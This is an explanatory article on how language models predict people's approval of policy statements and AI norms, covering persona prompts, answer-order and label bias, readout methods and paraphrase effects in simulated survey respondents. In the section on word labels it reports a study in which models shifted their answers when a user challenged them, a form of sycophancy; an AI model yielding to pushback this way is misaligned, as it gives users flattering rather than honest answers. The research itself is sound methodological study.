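# How prompt and persona wording affect language-model predictions of participant approval

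## How does a language model predict whether a participant would approve of a statement?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate how a particular person would rate a statement that the person has never seen. Researchers have used these estimates in processes that collect free-text opinions on a policy question and reduce them to a few statements. Some of these questions are about AI. In their first pilot, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked US residents how far chatbots should adapt to the individual user. Their paper, *Generative Social Choice*, also mentions experiments by Meta and OpenAI with public input on how AI systems should behave.

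An AI norm is a statement, proposed for public approval, of how AI systems should behave or how people should govern them, such as "A chatbot should ask before it stores personal details." A participant is a real person whose views a process should represent. Predicted approval is a language model's estimate of how a participant would rate or vote on a statement. The approval threshold is the level, such as 50% of participants, at which the statement counts as supported. To make an estimate, the model needs a written description of the participant, called a persona, which can be anything from a few demographic facts to a life story. A simulated respondent is a language model instructed to answer as that person would. Researchers call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample.

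### Why predict approval at all?

Unlike a referendum, which puts fixed options to voters, a process that writes new statements as it goes has no votes on a statement the model has just drafted, because nobody has read it yet. Even before drafting, as Fish and colleagues point out, the process must extrapolate from what participants have already said to tell which statements are worth writing.

A process could ask participants to rate every candidate statement, but the number of ratings grows quickly. With 40 statements and 100 participants, it would need 4,000. Participants in the *Generative Social Choice* surveys answered ten questions each and were told to expect to spend less than an hour, so 40 statements would mean four such sittings. The statements are also drafted in rounds, and what to write in the second round depends on whom the first round left without a suitable statement, so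 participants would have to stay available. Fish and colleagues sketch a version in which people propose and vote in every round, but acknowledge that it would be harder to scale. A model is much quicker. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), drafting, scoring and selecting statements for groups of 41 to 80 people took between 31 and 65 minutes of running time.

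### From a participant's answers to an expected rating

The revised version of the Fish paper demonstrates the prediction step using an August 2024 survey on abortion and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method doesn't depend on the topic, so it could also be used for AI norms.

One hundred US residents took the survey. Four questions asked for free text: how often they think about abortion and how it makes them feel, whether it should be legal, where their beliefs come from, and in what situation they would be unsure. A fifth asked them to state their position in exactly three sentences. Each person then rated five example statements on how well they captured their viewpoint, and explained every rating in writing. The scale had seven levels: 0 ("very poorly"), 1 ("poorly"), 2 ("moderately"), 3 ("well"), 4 ("very well"), 5 ("excellently") and 6 ("exceptionally"). Most of the levels are favorable so that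 people could distinguish among statements they broadly liked.

To predict one participant's rating of a new statement, Fish and colleagues put that whole record into a single prompt. The prompt first tells the model that it is a text-completion system helping a user fill out an opinion survey. It then lists the free-text questions with the participant's answers, the five example statements with the participant's ratings and explanations, and the new statement as question 11. The model has to reply with one of the seven options. The free text indicates what the person believes and why. The earlier ratings show how the person uses the scale, which free text mostly does not, since some people give 6s readily and others almost never do.

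A language model generates text in small units, or tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Here the reply comes down to one token, a digit from 0 to 6. Fish and colleagues therefore do not need to settle for the single digit that the model would print. They take the probabilities of all seven and average:

$$\hat{u}_i(\alpha)=\sum_{r=0}^{6} r\cdot p_i(r\mid\alpha)$$

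Here $\alpha$ is the statement, $i$ is the participant, and $p_i(r\mid\alpha)$ is the probability the model assigns to rating $r$ after reading that participant's record. The expected rating, $\hat{u}_i(\alpha)$, is between 0 and 6 and need not be a whole number. Three invented participants illustrate how the expected rating behaves.

| Participant | Probabilities of ratings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Expected rating | Most probable rating |
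|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.71 | 4 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 | 4.00 | 4 |
| C | 0, 0.40, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.60 | 4.00 | 6 |

For A, the sum is 0.05 + 0.26 + 0.60 + 1.20 + 1.00 + 0.60 = 3.71. A and B have the same most probable rating but different expected ratings. Fish and colleagues favor the expected rating mainly for this reason, because their process ranks participants by predicted rating and works poorly when many of them tie. B and C have the same expected rating, although the probabilities for B cluster around 4 and those for C are split between near-rejection and full agreement.

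Converting a rating into an approval requires choosing the minimum rating that counts as approval. Boehmer and colleagues say that a participant approves a statement at level $\ell$ if the rating is at least $\ell$. At level 4, the expected ratings in the table give two approvals out of three, while the most probable ratings give three out of three, even though both are calculated from the same model output.

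These ratings also differ from votes. The survey described an ideal summary as one that would capture all of a person's thoughts and feelings on abortion and include their reasoning. Someone could want a norm adopted and still rate it 2 because it leaves out their reasons. Anyone who treats such ratings as votes on an AI norm has to assume that this does not happen often, or ask a different question.

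### How close did the predictions come?

Fish and colleagues tested the method on statements that participants had already rated. For each of the 100 participants, they removed one of the five example statements from the prompt, left the other four in with their ratings, and had the model predict the removed statement's rating. They repeated this for every statement, which gave 500 predictions. The mean absolute error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

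They also checked whether the model ranked cases in the right order. Among pairs of the 500 cases with different real ratings, the model gave the higher prediction to the case with the higher real rating 86.7% of the time, with tied predictions counting as half. A predictor that always gave the same number would score 50%. The model rarely made mistakes when the real ratings were more than one step apart. Accuracy was 83.3% for pairs about the same statement and 87.4% for pairs from the same participant, so the model does not seem to have merely picked up which statements are popular or which people rate generously.

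These results are good, but the test was probably fairly easy. Ratings of two of the example statements, both in favour of legal abortion, correlated at 0.88, so when one was left out of the prompt, the model still had a close substitute. Most American adults have also had years to settle their views on abortion. Many AI norms will be newer to the people judging them, and their free-text answers may give a model less information.

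The 86.7% figure measures only how well the predictions match the order of the real ratings. Fish and colleagues needed to test only order because their selection process uses nothing else about the ratings. A count of approvals, however, depends on how high the ratings are. If every prediction were half a point higher, the order and the 86.7% figure would stay the same, but participant A in the table would move from 3.71 to 4.21 and become an approver at level 4. A test of order therefore cannot detect a shared shift, which is a change in predicted approval that moves many simulated respondents the same way at once. Fish and colleagues did find that their average predictions were roughly calibrated, meaning that they rose in line with the real ratings, which offers some reassurance for this prompt on this topic.

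### The first 100 participants never saw the new statements

In the actual run, the process relied only on predicted ratings. The goal was to choose five statements, each representing 20 of the 100 participants. In each round, the process drafted several candidates and kept the one whose 20th-highest predicted rating among the remaining participants was greatest. It then removed the 20 participants with the highest predicted ratings for that statement before starting the next round. None of the 100 participants rated the final statements, so a wrong prediction could change which statement won or whom it represented, and they had no chance to object.

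The check came from a second sample of 100 US residents. They rated ten statements in random order: the five from the process, and five that GPT-4o had written in a single call, with all the survey answers in front of it and no prediction step. Fish and colleagues then matched these new people to the five statements from the process, 20 to each, in whatever way gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 54 said that their matched statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", which makes 84 in the top two levels. The mean was 5.31, and only one person gave a rating below "well". (The earlier pilot on chatbot personalization, with a different scale, ended similarly: 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented.)

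It is less clear how much of this success comes from the predictions. The single-call slate, matched in the same way, put 78 people in the top two levels with a mean of 5.15, so the full process did better, but not by much. Matching also raises both results, because each person's score comes from a statement chosen to suit them. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74.

The second survey also could not show whether the model had been right about any individual in the first sample, because its participants were different people. It did not test majority support either, because a slate of this kind should give each segment of the public its own statement, and the segments disagreed. The 20 people matched to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three statements that favoured broad legality. A process that predicts whether more than half of the public approves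 of a given norm relies on the model more heavily than this one did.

### A participant's own record or a demographic profile

The prompt in *Generative Social Choice* includes a lot of text specific to the participant who wrote it. Much other work on simulated respondents uses far less. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) presents the task in its simplest form, in which the model receives a question $q$, a set of possible answers $A$ and a demographic profile $D$, with attributes such as sex, birth decade and religion, and predicts the most probable answer in $A$. The prompts in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) have the same parts. A variant in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adds examples of how similar respondents answered the question, which are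 real evidence of those respondents' opinions but not of the participant's.

Two participants with the same sex, birth decade and religion have the same demographic prompt, so the model predicts the same probabilities for both, however much they disagree with each other. The prediction is an estimate for a type of person. It would be the same if neither participant had taken part, which is awkward in a process meant to consult them. *Aplaud* (2026) studies the alternative, which is to predict a person's answers to new questions from their answers to earlier questions in the same survey.

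One estimate of how much a personal record improves accuracy comes from Park and colleagues, who built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that these simulated respondents scored about 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, while versions with only demographic facts scored about 70%. The scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched 68% of their answers.

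Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found a much smaller gain. They used a Dutch panel that surveys the same households year after year, and had models predict 500 people's answers from 2023. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly. With 34 background facts about each person, it matched 50.7%. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, and the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions, raised this to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained little from the personal record, roughly two percentage points each.

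The 15 points and the 2.4 points are not directly comparable, because exact matches and normalized scores are different measures. But the difference is large, and a likely explanation is how closely the earlier answers related to the question being predicted. In the Dutch test, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys on assorted subjects, and the model had to predict answers about subjects such as health, work and religion. Fish and colleagues asked five questions about abortion before predicting a rating about abortion. If so, people running a process for AI norms would have to ask participants about those norms, rather than rely on data they already hold, to get the benefit of personal records.

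The personal record improved predictions of the overall distribution of answers more than predictions of individual answers. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and real distributions on a scale where 0 means identical. For GPT-5.4, the distance fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.375 with background facts and 0.306 with the fullest record. A silicon sample can therefore get closer to the real distribution while still getting nearly half of the individual answers wrong.

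### What the prompt writer chooses

Even when the prompt includes the participant's own words, the prompt writer has to decide how to put the question to the model. Boehmer and colleagues happened to write two quite different prompts for the same task and the same model, GPT-4o, so their paper offers an early look at how much those decisions matter.

Boehmer and colleagues had less data than Fish and colleagues. They used only the comments that people had posted in an online consultation about the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with no ratings of example statements. Their first prompt asks for a score from 1 to 6 for how far the user would agree with a statement. A second score, for specificity, measures how much of the user's own detail the statement contains, because the model tended to favour short, generic statements. The final score is agreement minus $(6-\text{specificity})/5$, so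 a statement with agreement 5 and specificity 3 scores 4.4. Boehmer and colleagues set the weight on the second term to 1; a weight of 2 would lower this score to 3.8. The other prompt makes the model reason in four written steps and then give one score.

The consultation had recorded real votes, and 51 users had cast enough of them to check the predictions. Each prompt got the direction right for 84% of these users, giving higher average scores to comments they had voted for than to comments they had voted against. The prompts were equally accurate by this measure but differed a good deal about individuals. For 8 of the 51 users, one prompt got the direction right and the other got it wrong. The size of each user's gap between liked and disliked comments had a correlation of only 0.13 across the two prompts. This figure is rough, since with 51 users and ten votes each, some of the disagreement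 must be noise. Boehmer and colleagues welcome the disagreement because they wanted an independent check on their system, but it is less welcome for anyone who wants to know what a given participant thinks.

One full set of the prompt writer's choices is a configuration. It includes at least these:

- The wording of the statement, and of the question around it. People in the abortion survey answered "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?", while the model's version asked about the user's "full opinion". A rewording that should keep the meaning is a paraphrase.
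- The persona: demographic facts or the participant's own words, in full or in summary, with or without earlier ratings.
- The order of the answers and their labels. Fish and colleagues listed their scale from 0 upwards; Boehmer and colleagues listed the levels from 6 down.
- The readout, which is the rule that turns model output into a number. It may take the expected rating, the most probable one, or whatever score follows a stretch of written reasoning.
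- The model and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each reply.

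## How much do the order and labels of the answers change the result?

Changing the order of the answers or the letters that label them often changes predicted approval, even though neither has anything to do with the participant's views. A model that has to reply with a letter picks it the way it picks any other token, so the letter's probability depends on more than the meaning of the option. The letter may be common at the start of a sentence, or the model may lean towards the first or last option on a list. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) summarises earlier work that attributes the effect of position to the model's uncertainty between its top choices. Such uncertainty is likely when the question is about an AI norm that the participant has never discussed.

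### Asking in every order

To find such a preference, researchers ask the same question with the options in every order and compare the replies. Take the norm "A chatbot should ask before it stores personal details" and one simulated respondent, with invented numbers:

| Option A | Option B | Probability of the letter A | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Disapprove | 0.62 | 0.62 |
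| Disapprove | Approve | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The model prefers whichever answer comes first. Over the two orders, "approve" averages 0.53 and the letter A averages 0.59. Each answer has the letter A in half of the prompts, so a model that ignored letters and order would average 0.50 on A, however strongly it favoured one of the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, call the difference A-bias:

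$$\text{A-bias}=\bar{P}(\text{A})-\frac{1}{k}$$

Here $\bar{P}(\text{A})$ is the probability of the letter A, averaged over all orders, and $k$ is the number of options. In the example, the A-bias is 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09.

Option A is also the first option in both prompts, so the 0.09 could come from the letter or from the position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two in several older models by sometimes listing B above A. The letter mattered more, particularly in small models. They suspected that models favoured A because it often begins English sentences, and when they relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured I instead. Labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters but strengthened the preference for particular positions.

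*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested newer models on legal multiple-choice questions and found that an answer's position affected the choice more than its letter. The favoured letter also varies between models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a balanced set of 1,000 questions on which LLaMA-30B chose A most often (34.6% of the time) and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C (32.3%). A prompt writer therefore can't apply one standard correction and has to measure the bias of the model in use.

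### The census questions

The best-known evidence, now mostly of historical interest, comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The US Census Bureau had real answers from about 3.2 million people. All the models had substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the answer labelled A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer, which tended to give the same letter whatever the question. Training a model to follow instructions did not reduce the bias. GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too many men when the answers to the sex question were in their usual order, and one with too many women when the order was reversed.

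Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a sample of them when there were too many. After this averaging, models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question, even on whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most people answer no. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but mostly came no closer to those of the real population. GPT-4 did best, but its averaged answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

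These prompts did not describe anybody, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a model predicts approval by a participant whose record it has read. Averaging over the two answer orders can also mislead. A model that always replied "A" would give every AI norm exactly 50% approval, which would look like a divided public on a chart.

### Reversing a rating scale

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, ran a test closer to predicted approval. They gave a model ten short personas, such as "a person with a conservative or politically right-wing view of the world", and questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. They reversed the answer scale for a random half of the samples. They then converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a given number meant the same opinion in both halves, and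 compared the two averages.

Reversing the order of the answers lowered the averages by about 0.20, from 0.48 to 0.26 for the liberal persona and from 0.44 to 0.27 for the conservative persona. The averages for all ten personas moved towards the options late in the list. On the seven-level scale that Fish and colleagues used for abortion statements, a shift of 0.20 would be 1.2 points, more than the 0.93-point average error of their predictions.

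Changing the order of the answers moved the averages far more than changing the persona from liberal to conservative did. This comparison may somewhat understate the personas' effect, because the averages cover questions on many topics and political differences can cancel out. Williams and colleagues suggest that the order effect may be so strong because the model, Phi-3-mini, is small, with about 3.8 billion parameters. Their prompt may also have pushed the model towards late options, because it included a sample answer numbered 4, the last number on its list.

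### Larger and newer models

Answer order now barely affects the strongest models on questions with a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission exam in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling.

Results are less settled for questions of opinion and judgment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models policy scenarios with the answers in random order. On one set of two-option questions, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. Since each answer came second about half the time, moving an answer from first place to second raised its share of GPT's choices by 23.6 points on average (61.8 − 38.2), which is as large as the effect in Phi-3-mini. But on another two-option set, all three models were within 0.3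 points of an even split. Large, recent models can evidently still be sensitive to answer order, and a model that is stable on one set of questions may not be stable on another.

Few tests of answer order have used simulated respondents on recent models, and those tests are small. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) includes one with three models and 72 replies. For a model named Terra, reversing the display order changed the loneliness gap between simulated age groups from 0.500 to −1.667, so the other age group now seemed lonelier. The gaps for Mistral and DeepSeek moved by about a third of a point but did not reverse. With six replies per cell, the test can only suggest that order might matter.

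Using words as answer labels can also change the result. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), changing neutral A/B options to yes/no in English increased the answers equivalent to B by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Newer models seem much less prone to this. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked ten frontier models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these, and the surplus or shortage of yeses was at most 6.6 percentage points. But when a user's message challenged the model's earlier answer, the balance moved towards "no" by up to 26.4 points, so a correction measured with one prompt may not suit another.

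### From the model's output to an answer

The same model can also seem more or less sensitive to order depending on the readout. Readouts fall into three main families:

- First-token methods take the probabilities of the possible answers at the first token of the reply, as Fish and colleagues did with the digits 0 to 6.
- Restricted methods let the model generate a reply but block everything except a fixed format, such as a field that accepts only the listed answers. In one version, the model writes out a percentage for every answer.
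- Open methods let the model write freely, and then ask it to classify its own text under one of the answers.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods from these families, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. The models were given descriptions of real respondents and predicted their votes in US and German elections and their answers to seven US questions on social change. Each question came in four formats, with full-text or lettered options in the original or reversed order. Ahnert and colleagues measured how well the four predictions for each person agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with ordinary first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to choose a listed answer in a fixed format, and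 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its text. For models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement was no higher than 0.34 with any method.

How the answer was read from the model also affected accuracy. Ahnert and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Compared with first-token probabilities, the restricted choice raised the score by 0.15 for the US vote and by 0.22 to 0.24 for the two German votes. On the social-change questions, which most resemble ratings of an AI norm, the gain was only 0.015 and could have been due to chance. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not consistently help.

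Ahnert and colleagues advise against using any first-token method. This advice may not apply to the work of Fish and colleagues. Their prompt contained a participant's own words and four ratings in the required format, and their predictions did well against real ratings. Part of the problem in the 2025 comparison was that first-token methods produced more invalid answers, especially with models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Still, anyone relying on first-token probabilities could also run a restricted choice and see whether the approvals change.

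A cleaner test keeps the model's output fixed and changes only how the researcher uses it. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) did this with 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale and no text. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 real employees and answered a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey as those employees. To turn the probabilities into answers, the researchers rounded the expected rating, took the most probable rating, or drew a rating at random according to the probabilities. They then scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled the human data overall.

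Jev 1.13, the best decision model, scored 0.681 with rounding and 0.786 with the most probable rating. These scores would rank 27th and 5th among 47 ordinary language models. Most of the improvement came from the noisiest of the score's five components, so it is weak evidence that the most probable rating is the better readout. Random draws brought every model's distribution of answers closer to the human one, but weakened the relationships between answers to different questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend choosing the readout before seeing the scores, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can pick which of these properties to sacrifice.

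### Order effects in human surveys

People are sensitive to order too. Didenko and colleagues cite survey research in which people favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Williams and colleagues cite two older survey studies and describe the effects in people as generally modest, compared with the strong effects in their model. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that models don't reliably make the same mistakes as people.

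Answer order also distorts the total less when its effect on people is modest than when a model is biased toward a position. People differ in how carefully they read, and many have firm opinions that reordering the answers won't change. In a silicon sample, one model produces everyone's answers, so any bias toward a position can affect all the predictions at once.

### What averaging over orders repairs

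Survey researchers have long randomised the order of answers, and doing the same with models partly works. Two options need two prompts to cover both orders. Seven options have 5,040 possible orders, but rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position takes only seven prompts. A shuffled rating scale makes little sense, so researchers usually run it forwards and backwards. In the loneliness study, each number kept its meaning and only the display order changed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a reversal that kept the numbers in place and swapped their meanings, so it also tested whether a model favours particular numbers.

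Spending part of a budget on prompts with different answer orders works better than spending it all on repeating the same prompt. In a comparison that Didenko and colleagues cite, GPT-4 reached 60.9% agreement with repeated sampling and 62.5% when part of the same budget went to different orders. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 still chose one position up to 91.67% of the time, and they removed the preference only by averaging over all 32 versions of their prompt.

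Averaging the two orders cancels a position preference completely only if the preference shifts the probability by the same amount in each order. Huang and Zhang point out that this fails near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model would give approval a probability of 0.90 if order had no effect, and that listing approval first adds 0.20 while listing it second subtracts 0.20. The first order gives 1.00, because a probability can't go higher, and the second gives 0.70, so the average is 0.85 instead of 0.90. Averaging would therefore make widely supported norms look slightly less popular than in the model's unbiased estimate, and widely opposed norms slightly more popular.

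The result also depends on when the prompt writer averages over the two answer orders. Suppose 100 simulated respondents all have the probabilities in the earlier table, 0.62 and 0.44. Averaging the probabilities gives 53% approval. Taking the most probable answer in each order gives 100 approvals in one order and none in the other, which averages to 50%. Averaging each respondent's probabilities first and then taking the most probable answer gives 100%.

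Individual predictions can also change with option order even when the total barely does. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports a test that rotated three options, one of which was to decline to answer. The overall share of declined questions under a single fixed order differed by only 0.21 points from the average over all three orders. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and declining when only the order changed. Such switches might have little effect on a count of approvals, since those in opposite directions cancel. But a process like that of Fish and colleagues, which uses the predictions to decide which participants a statement represents, could still assign some participants to the wrong statement.

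## Does rewording a statement change its predicted approval?

Predicted approval can change when a prompt writer rewords a statement without changing its meaning. It can also stay almost the same after a small edit that gives the statement a quite different meaning. Averaging over answer orders fixes neither problem, because both depend on the statement and not on the list of answers. Two pairs of AI norms, with invented figures, illustrate them:

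| Original | Reworded | Change in meaning | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A chatbot should ask before it stores personal details." | "Before storing personal details, a chatbot should ask." | None | 61% → 48% |
| "A company should publish every safety test that its chatbot fails." | "A company should publish every safety test that its chatbot passes." | Large | 72% → 71% |

Both sentences about personal details describe the same behavior, so a fall in predicted approval from 61% to 48% would be an error unless real participants also liked the reworded sentence less. The edit to the safety-test norm replaces a single word but changes the meaning, because a company that publishes the tests its chatbot passes is more or less advertising. Participants would probably rate that norm lower, and a prediction of 71% does not reflect the difference.

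### Fifty ways to ask for sneakers

The most careful study of rewording with simulated respondents comes from market research. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) examines surveys that test which of two messages does better with a set of personas. Comparing two candidate norms by their predicted approval has the same structure.

Helm and Priebe had a language model write 100 shopper personas, each with an age, gender, occupation, income bracket and marital status. They then told ten models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families to answer as these shoppers. In each prompt, they quoted a customer who wanted to buy sneakers or boots and asked whether the shopper would be interested in the product. The model could answer only yes or no. They used 50 paraphrases of the sneakers sentence, such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers", and 25 of the boots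 sentence. They ran every paraphrase with every persona 20 times on each model, for a total of 1.5 million requests.

They then split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different messages. Both halves were about sneakers, so any significant difference between them was a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, a valid test should give a false alarm in about 5% of runs. Two standard tests for paired answers, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gave false alarms in more than 80% in some settings.

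The sign test's results were less extreme for individual models, but its false-alarm rate with 50 personas was still between 31% and 72% for nine of the ten. The tenth, Qwen3-0.6B, always answered yes, so its answers could not differ. With only 10 personas, the rate for the other nine was between 0% and 32%, so adding simulated respondents made the conclusion less trustworthy.

Some of the paraphrases are loose. One refers to running shoes and another to comfortable athletic shoes, and a shopper might reasonably want the second but not the first. A few of the differences between the halves may therefore be sensible reactions to different products. Helm and Priebe let the researcher decide which sentences count as equivalent, and this decision would be harder for an AI norm. For example, a lawyer might distinguish between "A chatbot should ask before it stores personal details" and "A chatbot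 should obtain consent before it stores personal details", although they look like paraphrases.

### The shift that all personas share

The false alarms come from the way a paraphrase affects many personas at once. Helm and Priebe describe this with a statistical model in which the probability of a yes depends on the persona's baseline and two kinds of shift:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ij})=\operatorname{logit}(p_i)+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

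Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that persona $i$ says yes to paraphrase $j$, and $p_i$ is the persona's baseline probability. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so shifts can be added without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. The shared shift $u_j$ applies to every persona's reaction to paraphrase $j$, and the individual shift $\varepsilon_{ij}$ applies only to persona $i$'s reaction to it. If one message really has more appeal than the other, the constant $\beta_1$ is also added to the logit for each of its paraphrases.

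Both shifts average zero over many paraphrases. Their combined variance is $1/\gamma$, and the parameter $\rho$ (rho) is the portion of this variance that all personas share:

$$\operatorname{Var}(u_j)=\frac{\rho}{\gamma},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_{ij})=\frac{1-\rho}{\gamma}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, a new wording raises predicted approval for some personas and lowers it for others, and these changes mostly cancel in a large sample. When $\rho$ is 1, the new wording shifts every persona's predicted approval in the same direction and by the same amount on the logit scale, so the changes don't cancel.

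Helm and Priebe estimated $\rho$ at between 0.09 and 0.48 for the nine models whose answers varied, and all nine confidence intervals excluded zero. The low estimates came mostly from models whose answers were almost always or almost never yes. For the five models with a fair mix of answers, $\rho$ was between 0.39 and 0.48.

For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, the estimates were $\rho=0.45$ and $\gamma=0.40$, so the shared shift has a variance of 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 and a standard deviation of 1.06. Before any individual shifts, a paraphrase one standard deviation above average would move every persona with a 50% baseline to 74%, and one standard deviation below average would move them all to 26%. Shifts of this size could easily move a statement across an approval threshold.

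### Why the standard tests fail

The sign test counts how many personas said yes more often to one message than to the other. If no persona has a real preference, each is equally likely to lean either way. With 50 independent personas, the count would then be between 18 and 32 in about 97% of runs, so a count outside this range is evidence of a difference.

Personas that share a shift are not independent. If the correlation between any two personas' leanings is 0.2, the variance of the count is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times as large as it would be for independent personas, and the count falls outside the range in roughly half of all runs. The 50 personas then carry about as much information as five independent ones, and adding thousands more would hardly help. The Wilcoxon test also uses the size of each persona's preference, but it too assumes that the personas are independent.

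The problem arises only if the two messages have different shared shifts. Helm and Priebe's equations use the same shifts for the paraphrases of both messages, so the shifts would largely cancel when the researcher subtracts one message's result from the other's. But in the sneaker comparison, the halves contained different sentences, each with its own shift. Two candidate norms would also normally differ in wording.

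### A test that counts paraphrases

Helm and Priebe use a permutation test that treats the paraphrase, not the persona, as the unit of evidence. They pair each paraphrase of one message with a paraphrase of the other. For each pair, they average the difference in yes-rates over all personas, then average these differences over all pairs. If the messages are equally appealing, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. They therefore flip the signs at random many times and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

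In an invented example, six pairs of paraphrases give differences of +12, −4, +9, +15, −6 and +10 percentage points, an average of 6 points in favour of the first message. Six differences have 64 possible patterns of signs, and 12 of these give an average at least 6 points from zero. The p-value is 12/64, or 0.19, so this advantage could easily be due to the choice of paraphrases. A sign test across personas on the same data might still show overwhelming support for the first message if most personas had followed the shared shifts.

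On the split sneaker paraphrases, the permutation test gave false alarms in 2% to 8% of runs with 50 personas, for the nine models whose answers varied. Its main weakness is that it needs enough paraphrases. Five pairs give only 32 sign patterns, and two of these, the real pattern and its mirror image, always produce averages as far from zero as the real one. The exact p-value therefore cannot be below 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

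More paraphrases also help for a deeper reason. With $N$ personas, $M$ paraphrases and $R$ repeats of each question, the variance of the average for one message is roughly

$$\frac{\rho}{\gamma M}+\frac{1-\rho}{\gamma NM}+\frac{s}{NMR}$$

on the logit scale, where $s$ is the random variation in a single reply. Repeats reduce only the last term. More personas reduce the last two but leave the shared shifts alone. Only more paraphrases reduce all three.

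The comparison of sneakers and boots supports this. With 50 personas, five paraphrases and five repeats, the permutation test detected a difference for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model in 49% of runs. Raising the number of repeats to 20 left this at 49%, but using the same number of requests for 20 paraphrases with five repeats each raised it to 100%. For Qwen3-32B, the three figures were 28%, 29% and 90%. These results probably somewhat exaggerate the advantage of adding paraphrases, because five pairs can't give an exact p-value below 5%. The test detected differences with five paraphrases only because it sampled the sign patterns at random.

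The result also depended on the model. Within each family, the size of the difference between sneakers and boots rose and fell irregularly as the models got larger, and Helm and Priebe report that even its direction can vary within a family. Their most explicit example compares two families: Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model favoured sneakers, while Qwen3-8B favoured boots. However, the permutation test found a difference for Qwen3-8B in only 7% of runs with 50 personas and 20 paraphrases, which weakens the example.

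We should not assume that these estimates of $\rho$ hold unchanged for AI norms. Five demographic facts about a shopper give the model little reason to answer one way or the other, so the wording of the message may have had an unusually large effect. Giving the model a participant's own comments and earlier ratings could well reduce that effect.

### Rewording policy statements

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) is a closer match in subject matter, though without personas. The researchers asked four small open models to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the entrance. They reworded the statements in four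 ways that keep the meaning: switching between active and passive, moving the emphasis with "It is … that", moving it with "What … is", or replacing a verb with a phrase such as "make a request for".

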